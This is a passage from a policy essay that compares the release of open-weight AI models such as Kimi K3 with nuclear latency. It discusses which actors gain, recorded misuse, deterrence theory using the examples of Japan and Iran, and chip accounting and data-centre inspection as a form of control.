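How much a release adds for a particular actor depends on what that actor could have used instead. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) lists the substitutes open to sophisticated adversaries: developing a model themselves, stealing one, distilling one, buying access through intermediaries, or waiting for a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers can do little except wait, so they get nearly the full benefit of publication. Commey also points out that a model as large as K3 is useful only to actors with the hardware to run it.

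The United States and China gain the least capability from open models, because companies in both countries train models at or near the frontier. Their armed forces can still use an open model without asking its developer. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a version of Meta's Llama for intelligence work, although Meta's licence forbade military use.

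Smaller states gain far more. Few of them could train anything like K3, but any government with a modest computing centre can run it, and no foreign supplier can switch it off. Access to K3 adds less to their ability to attack than it might seem, because intelligence services could already buy intrusion tools from commercial suppliers, and an espionage campaign also requires targets, infrastructure and people who can use the information collected.

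Firms are probably the largest group of users, and most want an open model for ordinary reasons such as price and keeping their data on their own machines. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* recorded 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 within its first month. Some of these were automated or repeated, so fewer than 410,000 people downloaded the model, but nobody could investigate more than a tiny fraction of the downloads.

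Criminal groups are probably drawn to open-weight models mainly by cost and privacy. Many could already get help from hosted models by disguising their requests or using stolen accounts, but a provider might notice and cut them off halfway through. A group that runs the model on its own server avoids that risk. Doing so takes some technical skill, which ransomware gangs generally have, and the daily rent for 16 chips is small compared with a typical ransom.

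Individuals can now run smaller models on their own computers, though not K3. Epoch estimates that these models are up to a year behind the best. Taken together, the estimates suggest that a capability that first appears in a hosted model becomes available to groups that can rent a server after roughly two to seven months on most measures, and to individuals after about a year. The delay for groups renting servers can be longer for capabilities that the usual tests measure badly.

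### Computers and laboratories

Harm does not rise in proportion to the number of people who have a model. If N people have it, a share q of them want to cause a particular harm, and a share r of those succeed, the expected number of successes is N × q × r.

Suppose a million people have the model and one in 100,000, or ten people, wants to do harm. If the harm takes only a computer and a badly protected target, perhaps half of them succeed, causing five attacks. If it also takes a laboratory, materials and months of practice, perhaps one in a hundred succeeds, and the expected number of attacks is 0.1. These figures are invented, but they show why publication affects the two kinds of harm differently. Publication raises N for both. It can also raise r a good deal for attacks by computer, whereas the 2025 trial with novices found no clear improvement in completing laboratory work.

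Biological misuse may still be the greater danger despite the smaller number, because one successful attack could kill more people than thousands of computer intrusions. Open models also offer fewer obstacles to anyone looking for advice. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it used for comparison, and anyone with a copy of the model can remove its restrictions. The remaining protection is that an attacker still needs a laboratory, materials and practice, none of which the model developer controls.

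### Recorded misuse

The largest body of evidence concerns harms that need no equipment beyond a computer. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove images of child sexual abuse from the internet, found more than 20,000 AI-generated images on one criminal forum in a single month. It assessed about 11,000 of them and judged that nearly 3,000 broke British law. It reported that offenders could legally download all the software they needed for free and use it offline.

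Evidence from cyberattacks is thinner. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported malicious software that used Alibaba's open Qwen model to generate commands, then ran them on the victim's computer. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group in Russian military intelligence. That summer the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots sold to criminals under the name WormGPT. One ran on Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, and the other on xAI's hosted Grok. A month or two later another security company, ESET, announced the first ransomware to rely on an AI model, the smaller version of gpt-oss. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University.

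These cases show that attackers use open models, but not that they needed them. The Russian group had been breaking into networks for years without AI, and WormGPT's sellers evidently found hosted and open models interchangeable. But the record almost certainly misses many cases, because only the operator of a private server can search the logs of an open model running on it. The Russian case came to light partly because the software contacted Qwen through the hosting service Hugging Face, which left traces that a local copy would not have.

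In June 2026, without waiting for clearer evidence, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep such capabilities from malicious users, and agrees.

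Nobody has documented a biological or chemical attack that depended on an open model. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, treats such an attack as a future event. It examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to one, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions, which few warnings in this field offer. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines the growing risk that open AI will spread among malicious non-state actors and why policy has not kept up.

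Both assessments seem right to direct attention beyond states, but they mainly cover what could happen. The evidence so far supports serious concern about abusive images and moderate, growing concern about cyberattacks. It also supports concern about biology, but that evidence comes from tests and trials because there are no cases.

### A few dozen states and no individuals

Nuclear latency spread slowly enough for scholars to list every case. Fuhrmann and Tkach list 31 countries that gained it between 1939 and 2012, about one every two years and four months. No company or private person is on the list, because nobody outside a government has run an enrichment or reprocessing plant for a weapon. Kimi K3, by contrast, had seven commercial hosts on its first day.

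Another difference is that states got nuclear technology first, and treaties and inspections applied to private suppliers mainly through their governments. Private companies are the first to have advanced AI models, and once a model is published, a foreign ministry, a ransomware gang and a student can all get it at the same time. What each does with it then depends only on their hardware, skill and intentions.

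A list of latent countries would therefore be of little use for AI. Almost every state could run K3 and so would be on the list, while the groups that worry UNIDIR would be missing. A useful measure would have to estimate how long each kind of actor would need to become capable of each kind of harm. A criminal group might need a few days to become capable of a routine computer intrusion, while an individual might still need years to become capable of making a biological weapon, or might never manage it. These estimates would also need frequent revision, because a company anywhere in the world can change them by releasing a model's weights. Nuclear latency, by contrast, usually changes when a country builds or closes a plant, which outsiders have some chance of seeing.

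## Japan's latent deterrent and the states that hold model weights

Almost any government could run a model such as Kimi K3, and most will never use one to do harm. Nuclear scholars have long asked what a state gains from a dangerous capability it does not use. One of their standard examples is Japan, which could build a bomb fairly quickly but has chosen not to.

### Plutonium, plants and promises

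Japan had about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). Britain and France were storing 34.5 tonnes of it, and the other 9.9 tonnes were in Japan. At the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms per bomb, the domestic stock alone would be enough for about 1,200 weapons. Almost all of it is in reactor fuel or in powder for making fuel, mixed with uranium, so Japan would have to process it again before using it in a weapon.

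Japan may soon be able to separate more plutonium. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expects construction of a large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in northern Honshu, to finish by March 2027, though the plant will not recover any plutonium before then. Jiji Press' *Japan White Paper Highlights Importance of Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2026) reports the government's reasons as energy security and less reliance on foreign resources.

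Japan has also accepted several restraints. It belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has signed the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access. In June 2026 the IAEA concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. Japan also keeps precise accounts of its plutonium. Its reprocessing plants hold almost 3.8 tonnes, of which the Cabinet Office lists 3.2 kilograms as unaccounted for in 2025, a gap that measurement error or powder sticking to equipment could explain.

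Under its Three Non-Nuclear Principles, Japan has also promised not to possess nuclear weapons, produce them or let them into the country. It relies instead on a US promise to defend it. The government is now considering allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in an emergency while keeping the principles themselves, according to a Kyodo report summarised in Xinhua's *Japan mulls allowing nuclear weapons entry in emergencies in security policy review* (2026). The weapons would presumably be American, so the change would strengthen the US guarantee without affecting Japan's own option to build nuclear weapons.

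### Deterrence without a weapon

In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would build nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann opens *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* with this threat and describes three forms of latent deterrence. In deterrence by proliferation, the punishment is that the state acquires a bomb, which its rivals then have to live with. In deterrence by delayed attack, the state threatens to build a bomb during a war and use it. Deterrence by doubt works on an attacker who is unsure whether the state already has one. For example, before the 1991 ground war against Iraq, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Iraq might have a nuclear device, although it did not.

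All of these are weaker deterrents than a finished weapon. An attacker may win the war or destroy the plants before the bomb is ready. Building a bomb would also hurt the state that makes the threat, so others may not believe it would follow through. And the threat may provoke an attack. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered striking an adversary's nuclear plants.

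Fuhrmann argues that latent deterrence is most likely to work under three conditions. The state must be able to make bomb material, and its rivals must know this. It must also show credible restraint, because a rival that expects it to build the bomb anyway has no reason to hold back. Finally, the stakes must be high enough to make the threat believable. When Russian military planes briefly entered Japanese airspace in 2006, for example, nobody would have expected Japan to respond by building a bomb.

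The first condition depends on more than technical ability. In the early 1980s Belgium could perhaps have built a bomb sooner than Argentina, but only Argentina was working on bomb material, and only it worried other governments.

*U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (Fuhrmann, 2025) points out that Japan meets the conditions of means and restraint. American and Japanese officials have tried to use this. As vice-president, Joe Biden told Xi Jinping that Japan could build nuclear weapons "virtually overnight" if China did not help restrain North Korea. Satoshi Morimoto, a former Japanese defence minister, has said that the country's latency has great value as a deterrent. Such remarks show that officials believe in latent deterrence, but they are not evidence that it changed how China or North Korea acted.

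### Bargaining with an ally

States can also use nuclear latency to put pressure on their allies. Volpe (2018), in *Threatening Proliferation*, cites a 1975 American intelligence estimate describing how several allies had used the prospect of a bomb to win concessions from Washington. Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea wanted military help and firmer commitments, while Japan wanted the return of Okinawa, which the United States had controlled since the Second World War.

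To bargain in this way, a state must threaten to build the bomb and also promise to stop if it gets what it wants. Volpe argues that every technical step towards a weapon strengthens the threat but makes the promise harder to believe. The best time to bargain, which Volpe calls the "Goldilocks zone", is when the state first becomes able to produce bomb material.

A simple formula captures the argument. Let V be the cost to the United States if an ally acquires nuclear weapons, p₁ the chance that this happens if Washington refuses the ally's demand, and p₂ the chance if it agrees. The most that Washington should be willing to concede is then:

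V × (p₁ − p₂)

The figures below are invented to show how the difference can rise and then fall.

| The ally's position | Chance of a bomb if Washington refuses | Chance if Washington agrees | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No way to make bomb material | 5% | 2% | 3 points |
| First working plant | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| Weapon almost finished | 95% | 75% | 20 points |

Fuhrmann partly disagrees and thinks being closer to a bomb generally helps. A state can still reassure others by keeping to its treaties and avoiding work with no civilian use, such as preparing a test site. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Volpe explains how states extract concessions, while Fuhrmann mainly explains how they prevent attacks. A state that fears invasion has good reason to want a short path to the bomb, even if this makes its promises less convincing.

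The formula also shows how Japan could lose its leverage over Washington without changing anything at home. Donald Trump has endorsed the idea of a Japanese bomb in the past. If that became American policy, V would fall to zero, though Japan's latency might still worry China.

### Are latent states safer?

Statistical studies disagree on whether nuclear latency deters. Fuhrmann and Tkach, who built the dataset of enrichment and reprocessing plants, found preliminary signs that other states were less likely to target latent states in military disputes. Mehta and Whitlark, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, tested a wider range of military and bargaining outcomes and concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence".

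Fuhrmann's later work, which combines statistical models with 20 case studies, suggests a reason for the disagreement. It separates states with restrained programmes from states whose leaders have decided to build a bomb. States with a restrained programme and the means to make bomb material had fewer crises, their rivals' foreign policies moved closer to their own, and their adversaries were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. American allies in this group also hosted more US troops. States racing for a bomb deterred others less reliably and ran a greater risk of preventive attack. A study that averages the two groups could easily find no benefit.

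This is plausible, but cause and effect are hard to separate. Whitlark and Mehta found that lasting rivalries drive states towards latency, so latent states may face more threats for reasons unrelated to their plants. That would hide a real deterrent effect. But danger can also push a restrained government into a weapons programme, so states that stayed restrained would look safer partly because they faced less danger to begin with. With only about 30 latent states in history, no statistical method can fully settle the question.

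Japan is a poor test of latent deterrence because it has had an American security guarantee for as long as it has been latent. The evidence supports a modest benefit from latency for states in Japan's position, but nothing suggests that latency could replace the alliance. Iran had no comparable ally. Ankit Panda, quoted in Korea Economic Institute's *How the War in Iran Reshapes South Korea and Japan's Nuclear Strategy*, judges that Iran came close enough to a weapon to justify a preventive attack but not to deter one.

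### Peace through equal latency

Some early planners hoped that latency could keep the peace if every major power had it. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal report, an American plan for controlling atomic energy, proposed an international authority to run the dangerous plants. The report acknowledged that no guard force could stop a country from seizing the plants on its own soil. Instead, as Ford explains, it relied on other countries having similar plants and materials, so that a seizure would not leave them at a disadvantage.

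Jonathan Schell, an American writer and disarmament advocate, proposed a similar arrangement in *The Abolition* (1984), in which the nuclear powers would dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them. An aggressor would know that its victim could rearm and retaliate, so Schell expected this "weaponless deterrence" to work about as well as finished weapons while reducing the risk of accidental war. Leaders would only have to think a few steps further ahead.

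The main danger, which the economist Thomas Schelling had described in 1962, was that a country might start a war at once with whatever weapons it had if it believed another might rush to rearm. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz later made the related objection that states would hurry to build bombs to deny any rival even a short period of superiority.

The length of that period is easy to work out. Suppose country A needs a months to build a bomb, country B needs b months, and B notices d months after A has started. If B then starts at once, A is the only one with a bomb for

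d + b − a

months. If both need 12 months and B notices after three, A has a three-month monopoly. If B needs 18 months, the monopoly lasts nine, and A could use the time to bomb B's plants. Reciprocal plants make a and b roughly equal, and inspections shorten d, but in a crisis each side would still fear that the other had already begun. Ford doubts that Schell's arrangement would be stable, and Schelling's argument is a good reason to agree.

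None of these writers was thinking of AI, but published weights make countries more equal than the planners of 1946 could have. Everyone can have the same file, and the first country to download it gets no useful head start. The race Schelling described would therefore not begin over the file, though it could begin over unreleased models, computing hardware or secret access to a rival's networks.

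However, this kind of equality is not a deterrent. The 1946 plan relied on each government knowing which country had seized its plants and being able to respond in kind. The victim of an anonymous cyberattack may not know whom to retaliate against, and an individual attacker has no territory or power plants to lose.

### Guarantees and the treaty bargain

Export controls and inspections act on the supply of nuclear technology, while the most important tool for reducing demand for a bomb is an ally's promise of protection. The ally can also threaten to withdraw that promise. In 1975, when South Korea was trying to buy a reprocessing plant from France, the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, urged Washington to make clear to Seoul that "far more than our nuclear support is at stake", including the security relationship as a whole. South Korea still has no large plant for making bomb material.

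Security guarantees work only while the protected country believes in them. In March 2025 Polish prime minister Donald Tusk said it was time to look at opportunities related to nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann reads such remarks mainly as messages to Washington, and recommends answering them with troop deployments, joint exercises and public support. This advice depends on an American government that wants to keep its allies non-nuclear and is willing to pay for it.

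The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a different exchange. Whitlark and Mehta describe how the nuclear powers must help other members use peaceful nuclear technology in return for those members' restraint. But this help can spread latency. Ford rejects the common reading that every member therefore has a right to enrich uranium, and thinks that accepting it has made the problem much worse.

Assured fuel supply is meant to give a country the civilian benefit of an enrichment plant without the plant. A country that can depend on foreign fuel has less reason to enrich uranium itself, and since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members whose normal supply fails. This has not been enough for Japan, which is a close ally of several supplier countries but is still finishing Rokkasho so that it can depend less on foreign fuel.

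### Would guaranteed access to hosted models work?

By analogy, a country with advanced AI companies could guarantee its partners access to the best hosted models. The partners would have less need for open weights, and the providers could still watch for misuse. The guarantee would prevent dangerous releases only if the partners agreed to restrain themselves in return, most obviously by keeping their own developers from publishing dangerous models. Most countries have no developer capable of building such a model, so the exchange would matter mainly for the few that do.

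Reactor fuel is also much easier to guarantee. A power company can store enough to run for years, whereas a hosted model stops working the day its provider withdraws it. The closest equivalent to the reserve in Kazakhstan would be a copy of the weights in a neutral country, where a trusted operator would run the model and monitor for misuse if the original provider cut off service. This would make a cut-off less damaging, but it would also add another place where the weights could be stolen.

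Such a reserve would also not satisfy governments that want to keep their questions secret. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) summarises Chinese legal scholars' objections to foreign closed models: data leaves the country, nobody at home can oversee the system, and the owner can end the service. A closed model from a domestic company removes the first two problems, but its owner can still end the service.

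Even a carefully written guarantee might not convince its recipients. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, notes that the United States issued a rule in January 2025 capping developing countries' access to computing power, then rescinded it by May. Other governments therefore have little reason to assume that the United States would keep a promise about AI if its priorities changed.

### Open weights as insurance

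China supports open models largely because it is short of computing power. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent as much computing power as the United States and was two years behind as a result. In 2025 the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI, while their Chinese counterparts spent under $40 billion. Publishing the weights lets developers around the world improve Chinese models and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to them. Ministries, banks and the armed forces that have the weights can also run models offline on sensitive data, where no foreign supplier can interrupt them.

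Companies have their own motives for publishing weights. A product director at Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, said that the success of DeepSeek's R1 had shown how much attention an open model could attract. The director added that Americans would not trust a service hosted by a Chinese company, and that publishing the weights was therefore the only way into the American market.

Other governments use these models as insurance against losing a supplier. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen, a family of open models with nearly one billion downloads. Sharma describes how developers of the main Southeast Asian regional models have started from a mix of American and Chinese ones to avoid depending on either country. Sharma calls this a hedge, though not in the nuclear sense of keeping the option of a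 weapon open.

The insurance has limits, since a country needs more than model weights to run AI. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that consisted of a DeepSeek model on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day amid American pressure. Sharma compares such arrangements with Ethiopia's telephone network, which the Chinese company ZTE began building in 2006 with $1.5 billion of Chinese state credit. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia became so dependent on ZTE that it later split the follow-on work between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power.

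A country that adopts open models also depends on future releases. Chatham House cites reports that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by Chen Bing, a Chinese law professor, to let developers release basic models after a filing, require a security review for frontier models, and generally keep the most sensitive ones unpublished. If Beijing adopted something like this, Singapore could keep using the version of Qwen it already had, but it would gradually fall behind.

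Holding a model's weights reduces the leverage that others, such as a supplier, have over a government. Suppose a hosted model is worth $100 million a year to a government, and the best open model it can run is worth $70 million. Without the open model, a supplier who threatened to end the service could demand concessions worth up to $100 million a year. With it, the supplier could demand at most $30 million plus the cost of switching. This advantage lasts only as long as new releases keep the open model from falling too far behind.

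### Why a public file gives little leverage

Suppose instead that a government threatened to use Kimi K3 against a neighbour's computer networks and promised to give the model up in return for a concession. The promise would be worthless, because the government could download the file again the next day, and inspectors who can notice a few kilograms missing from tonnes of plutonium have no way to check that every copy of a file has been deleted. In Volpe's terms, p₁ and p₂ would be almost equal and the leverage would be close to zero. Fuhrmann's condition of credible restraint would fail for the same reason.

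The neighbour also has K3. This alone would not destroy the leverage, just as China, which has nuclear weapons, would still be worse off if Japan built some. But because K3 is public, the neighbour can run it on its own systems and repair many of the weaknesses it finds. Repairs take time and some old systems never receive them, so an attacker may keep an advantage, but most of that advantage comes from people and access that K3 does not supply.

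Owners of unpublished models can still grant or refuse access. This gives the United States leverage through its hosted models, and China has some through its control over future open releases. Using this leverage is risky. If Beijing threatened to stop foreign downloads, countries such as Singapore would have a strong reason to build on American models instead, and China would lose influence.

### Developers and individuals

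Demand-side tools could still influence the companies that decide whether to publish. These companies are few and known to governments, and they want things governments can offer. Moonshot published K3 partly because it lacked the chips to serve its own customers. Governments could offer developers computing power in return for keeping the most dangerous models unpublished, much as the treaty exchanges technology for restraint. China's security needs would not rule this out, because a developer can give its weights to ministries and banks without publishing them. The greater obstacle is that the United States would have to supply a rival with computing power that it has been trying to withhold.

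Individuals are much harder to reach. Cheap, reliable access to hosted models would attract many ordinary users, but people who intend harm have the strongest reason to avoid a provider who can watch them. In the earlier example of a million holders, ten of them dangerous, if 900,000 of the others switched to a hosted model and deleted their copies, the same ten would remain. The dangerous share would rise from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, but that would help investigators only if somebody had a list of the holders.

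A security guarantee does not deter a person who has no country to defend, and a treaty binds that person only if a government is willing to enforce it. Criminal punishment may discourage some people, but Fuhrmann cites criminology research showing that it deters less when it comes late, and someone who expects to remain anonymous may not fear it at all. Police, doctors and relatives sometimes persuade a person to give up a violent plan, but they have to notice that person first, and someone who works alone with a downloaded model gives them fewer chances.

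## Iran: inspections, limits, sabotage and air strikes against a programme that keeps its knowledge

When persuasion fails, governments can still try to keep a rival far from a bomb, as they have with Iran for two decades through inspections, negotiated limits, sabotage and air strikes. Iran still has no nuclear weapon and denies wanting one. US intelligence agencies and the IAEA say it stopped developing a warhead in 2003, though Israel and some experts believe it secretly continued parts of that work. Iranian engineers have known how to enrich uranium throughout this period, so outsiders could only try to lengthen the time Iran would need to build a weapon.

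### How inspectors account for uranium

IAEA safeguards are meant to verify that a state keeps its nuclear material out of weapons. The state declares its plants and stocks, and inspectors check the records against their own measurements. Between visits, seals and cameras help to show whether anyone has moved the material. The core of the method is a simple balance:

unaccounted material = (opening stock + receipts) − (removals + closing stock)

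Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 300. It should hold 900. If inspectors measure 895, they must decide whether a faulty scale, residue in the pipes or a theft explains the missing five. The method works because uranium cannot be in two places at once, so anyone who takes some leaves a shortage.

The IAEA judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", its term for the amount of material that could be enough for a bomb. That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. For uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, it rises to 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because that material needs further enrichment first.

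Inspectors also have to discover missing uranium early enough for governments to respond. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn highly enriched uranium into bomb components in one to three weeks, or less if the uranium was already metal. It would need three to twelve months if it started with low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore need to check highly enriched uranium more often than low-enriched uranium.

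Material accounting covers only what a state has declared. The IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol in 1997 because inspectors had found undeclared material in several countries. Iran stopped applying the protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors in February 2021. Since then, the IAEA has not known how many centrifuges Iran has.

### Sabotage, the 2015 agreement and the American withdrawal

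Breakout time depends mainly on two quantities. Let W be the enrichment work that remains before a state has enough material for one bomb, and R the amount of work its centrifuges can do in a month. Breakout time in months is then roughly:

t = W / R

Destroying centrifuges lowers R, and removing enriched uranium raises W because the state has to start again from less enriched material. Halving R and doubling W would make breakout take four times as long.

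Sabotage acted on R. The computer worm Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010 and most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant run at damaging speeds while their operators saw normal readings. Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges. The New York Times reported in 2012 that American officials believed the worm had delayed the programme by 18 to 24 months, but some experts were sceptical because Iran's enrichment had steadily recovered. The delay could have been much shorter, and nobody can observe how fast the programme would have grown without the worm.

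The 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers affected both quantities. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad, removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and accepted a cap of 3.67 per cent on enrichment. American officials estimated that breakout time rose by nine or ten months, from two or three months to about a year. This estimate is firmer than the one for Stuxnet because inspectors could measure the stocks and count the centrifuges. The agreement's main weakness was that many of its limits would expire after ten to fifteen years.

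The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* reports that, shortly before the 2025 strikes, the United States estimated Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in one to two weeks. Under the agreement, it would have taken a year. The American withdrawal contributed to this by removing Iran's reason for restraint, but Iran chose how far to expand its programme.

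The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2022 that American officials no longer expected a renewed agreement to restore the full year of breakout time, because Iran's programme had advanced too far. Iran could again ship out its uranium and store its centrifuges, but its engineers had since learned to run faster ones. If Iran broke the agreement again, R would rise more quickly.

### How much the June 2025 strikes achieved

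Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear plants on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck the sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. Israel also killed more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) collects the first assessments of how long the attacks had set the programme back, which ranged from a few months to many years. *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (Arab News, 2026) reports a later American assessment.

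| Source of the estimate | What it measured | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, first report | Setback to the programme | "Maybe a few months" |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | Time until Iran could enrich uranium again | Months |
| US intelligence agencies, later assessment | Time to build a bomb | Up from 3–6 months to about 9–12 |
| US Defense Department | Setback to the programme | One to two years |
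| Tulsi Gabbard, US director of national intelligence | Time to rebuild the three sites | Years |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Setback to Iran's ability to build weapons | Many years |

Some of these estimates are compatible. Iran might need years to rebuild Natanz and Fordow, but it doesn't need plants of that size to make one bomb. Before the attacks it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, a level that already takes most of the enrichment work needed for a weapon. The strikes lowered R sharply but left W small, so even a modest surviving or newly built plant could finish the work fairly quickly.

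Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, argued that it no longer mattered where the uranium was because the strikes had destroyed the plant that would turn it into metal. Iran does need to convert the uranium, but it could build another plant, and no outside inspector can confirm that it has not.

The later intelligence estimate is probably the best guide, because the first report came within days of the strikes and the officials who called them decisive had reasons to defend them. By the later estimate, the strikes added three to nine months to the time Iran would need to finish a bomb. Because this measures time to a finished bomb, it can't be compared directly with the year of breakout time under the 2015 agreement. The figures also don't reflect a disagreement about what counts as a bomb. Before the strikes, according to CSIS, American analysts thought Iran would need at least three months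 to assemble a deliverable weapon, while Israel's Mossad thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days.

The delay caused by the scientists' deaths is harder to estimate in months. David Albright, a former UN inspector, told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". The evidence on tacit knowledge partly supports this, but Iran has trained nuclear engineers for decades, and the survivors can teach others.

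### Losing sight of the uranium

Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms and estimated the rest from operating records. If the full amount was enriched to 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. This is consistent with the IAEA's figure of about ten bombs if the material were enriched further.

Nobody outside Iran knows for certain where the material is. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation by law a few days later. The two sides agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran declared the agreement void in November. According to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026), the Institute for Science and International Security, which Albright runs, thinks 265 to 287 kilograms may be buried at Isfahan,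 with up to 80 at Fordow and the rest at Natanz. Most of the material is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so Iran could move it without large vehicles if it could get into the tunnels. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic around the entrance at Isfahan.

Iran declared a separate enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

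The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Most of the targets were conventional, although Israel also hit several nuclear ones. After two months of war, US intelligence still estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb. Eric Brewer, a former intelligence analyst, told Reuters that the uranium was probably in deep sites that American bombs cannot reach. Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026) reports that American officials considered sending troops to retrieve the uranium, and that the Pentagon hurried to test weapons that might penetrate further.

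A ceasefire followed in April, and a memorandum in June gave the two sides until 17 August to settle the nuclear dispute, a deadline they missed. In early December Iran's foreign minister said the country was still willing to talk, but only after the United States met seven demands or took steps to build trust, as Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) reports. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in June, but by late November Iran had still not let them into any of the bombed plants.

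The strikes therefore increased the time Iran would need to build a bomb, but made it harder to tell whether Iran had started. A bomb that takes longer to build can still leave other governments less time to respond if they notice the work later. Suppose, using invented figures, that a bomb takes five months and inspectors would notice missing uranium within two weeks. Other governments then have at least four and a half months to respond. If strikes lengthen the work to eleven months but nobody notices for the first eight, they have only three, though intelligence agencies may well notice sooner.

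Force may also strengthen the wish for a weapon. INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* reports that in October 2025 Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Iran's supreme leader, said he would support building a bomb if he could return to the 1990s, when he was defence minister. During the June strikes, Iran's parliament drafted a bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then settled for suspending cooperation with the IAEA. One official's regret does not establish a change of policy, but Iran has also refused the most direct way to raise W again, which would be to send its enriched uranium abroad.

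These measures acted on uranium, machines, buildings or people, but none removed what Iran had already learned and written down. They delayed Iran by making it repeat physical tasks that its engineers understood, and the delay lasted only as long as the repetition took. The information in a released AI model is also permanent, and using it requires far fewer physical tasks.

### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

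Chips are the closest thing in AI to enriched uranium, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat them similarly. Under the plan, sellers would record who receives each advanced chip, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres to check the chips against these records, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor the sites between visits, as they do in nuclear plants. Owners would have to prove that they had destroyed worn-out chips.

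Features built into the chips could help account for them. A chip can work out which country it is in by timing signals to several known points. Manufacturers could also design chips to stop working unless they regularly receive an authorisation code. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that such features would not be perfectly secure and would reduce smuggling without ending it.

Chips are easier to count than uranium, because inspectors can check serial numbers instead of weighing powder or gas. But it is hard to decide how many missing chips would be significant. Suppose a country has 100,000 advanced chips and loses track of 1 per cent of them in a year through breakages, poor paperwork or theft. The missing 1,000 would be too few to train a leading model, which takes tens of thousands. But Kimi K3 runs on 16, so they would be enough for 62 installations of it. Chip accounting can therefore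 protect against secret training much better than against the secret use of a published model.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but a data centre can switch from serving customers to training a dangerous model without changing its equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest letting AI systems examine the code and commands on site and report only whether the operator had followed the rules, so that no human inspector would see trade secrets. They call this speculative but increasingly plausible. Both sides would have to trust the inspecting system, which might be as hard to negotiate as access for human inspectors.

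They also expect satellites to find undeclared data centres easily. Iran's missing plant at Isfahan calls for some caution, but a large data centre is much harder to hide than a centrifuge hall. The largest use hundreds of megawatts or more and have to get rid of the heat. A network of small sites would be harder to spot, although spreading a training run across them makes it slower and more complicated.

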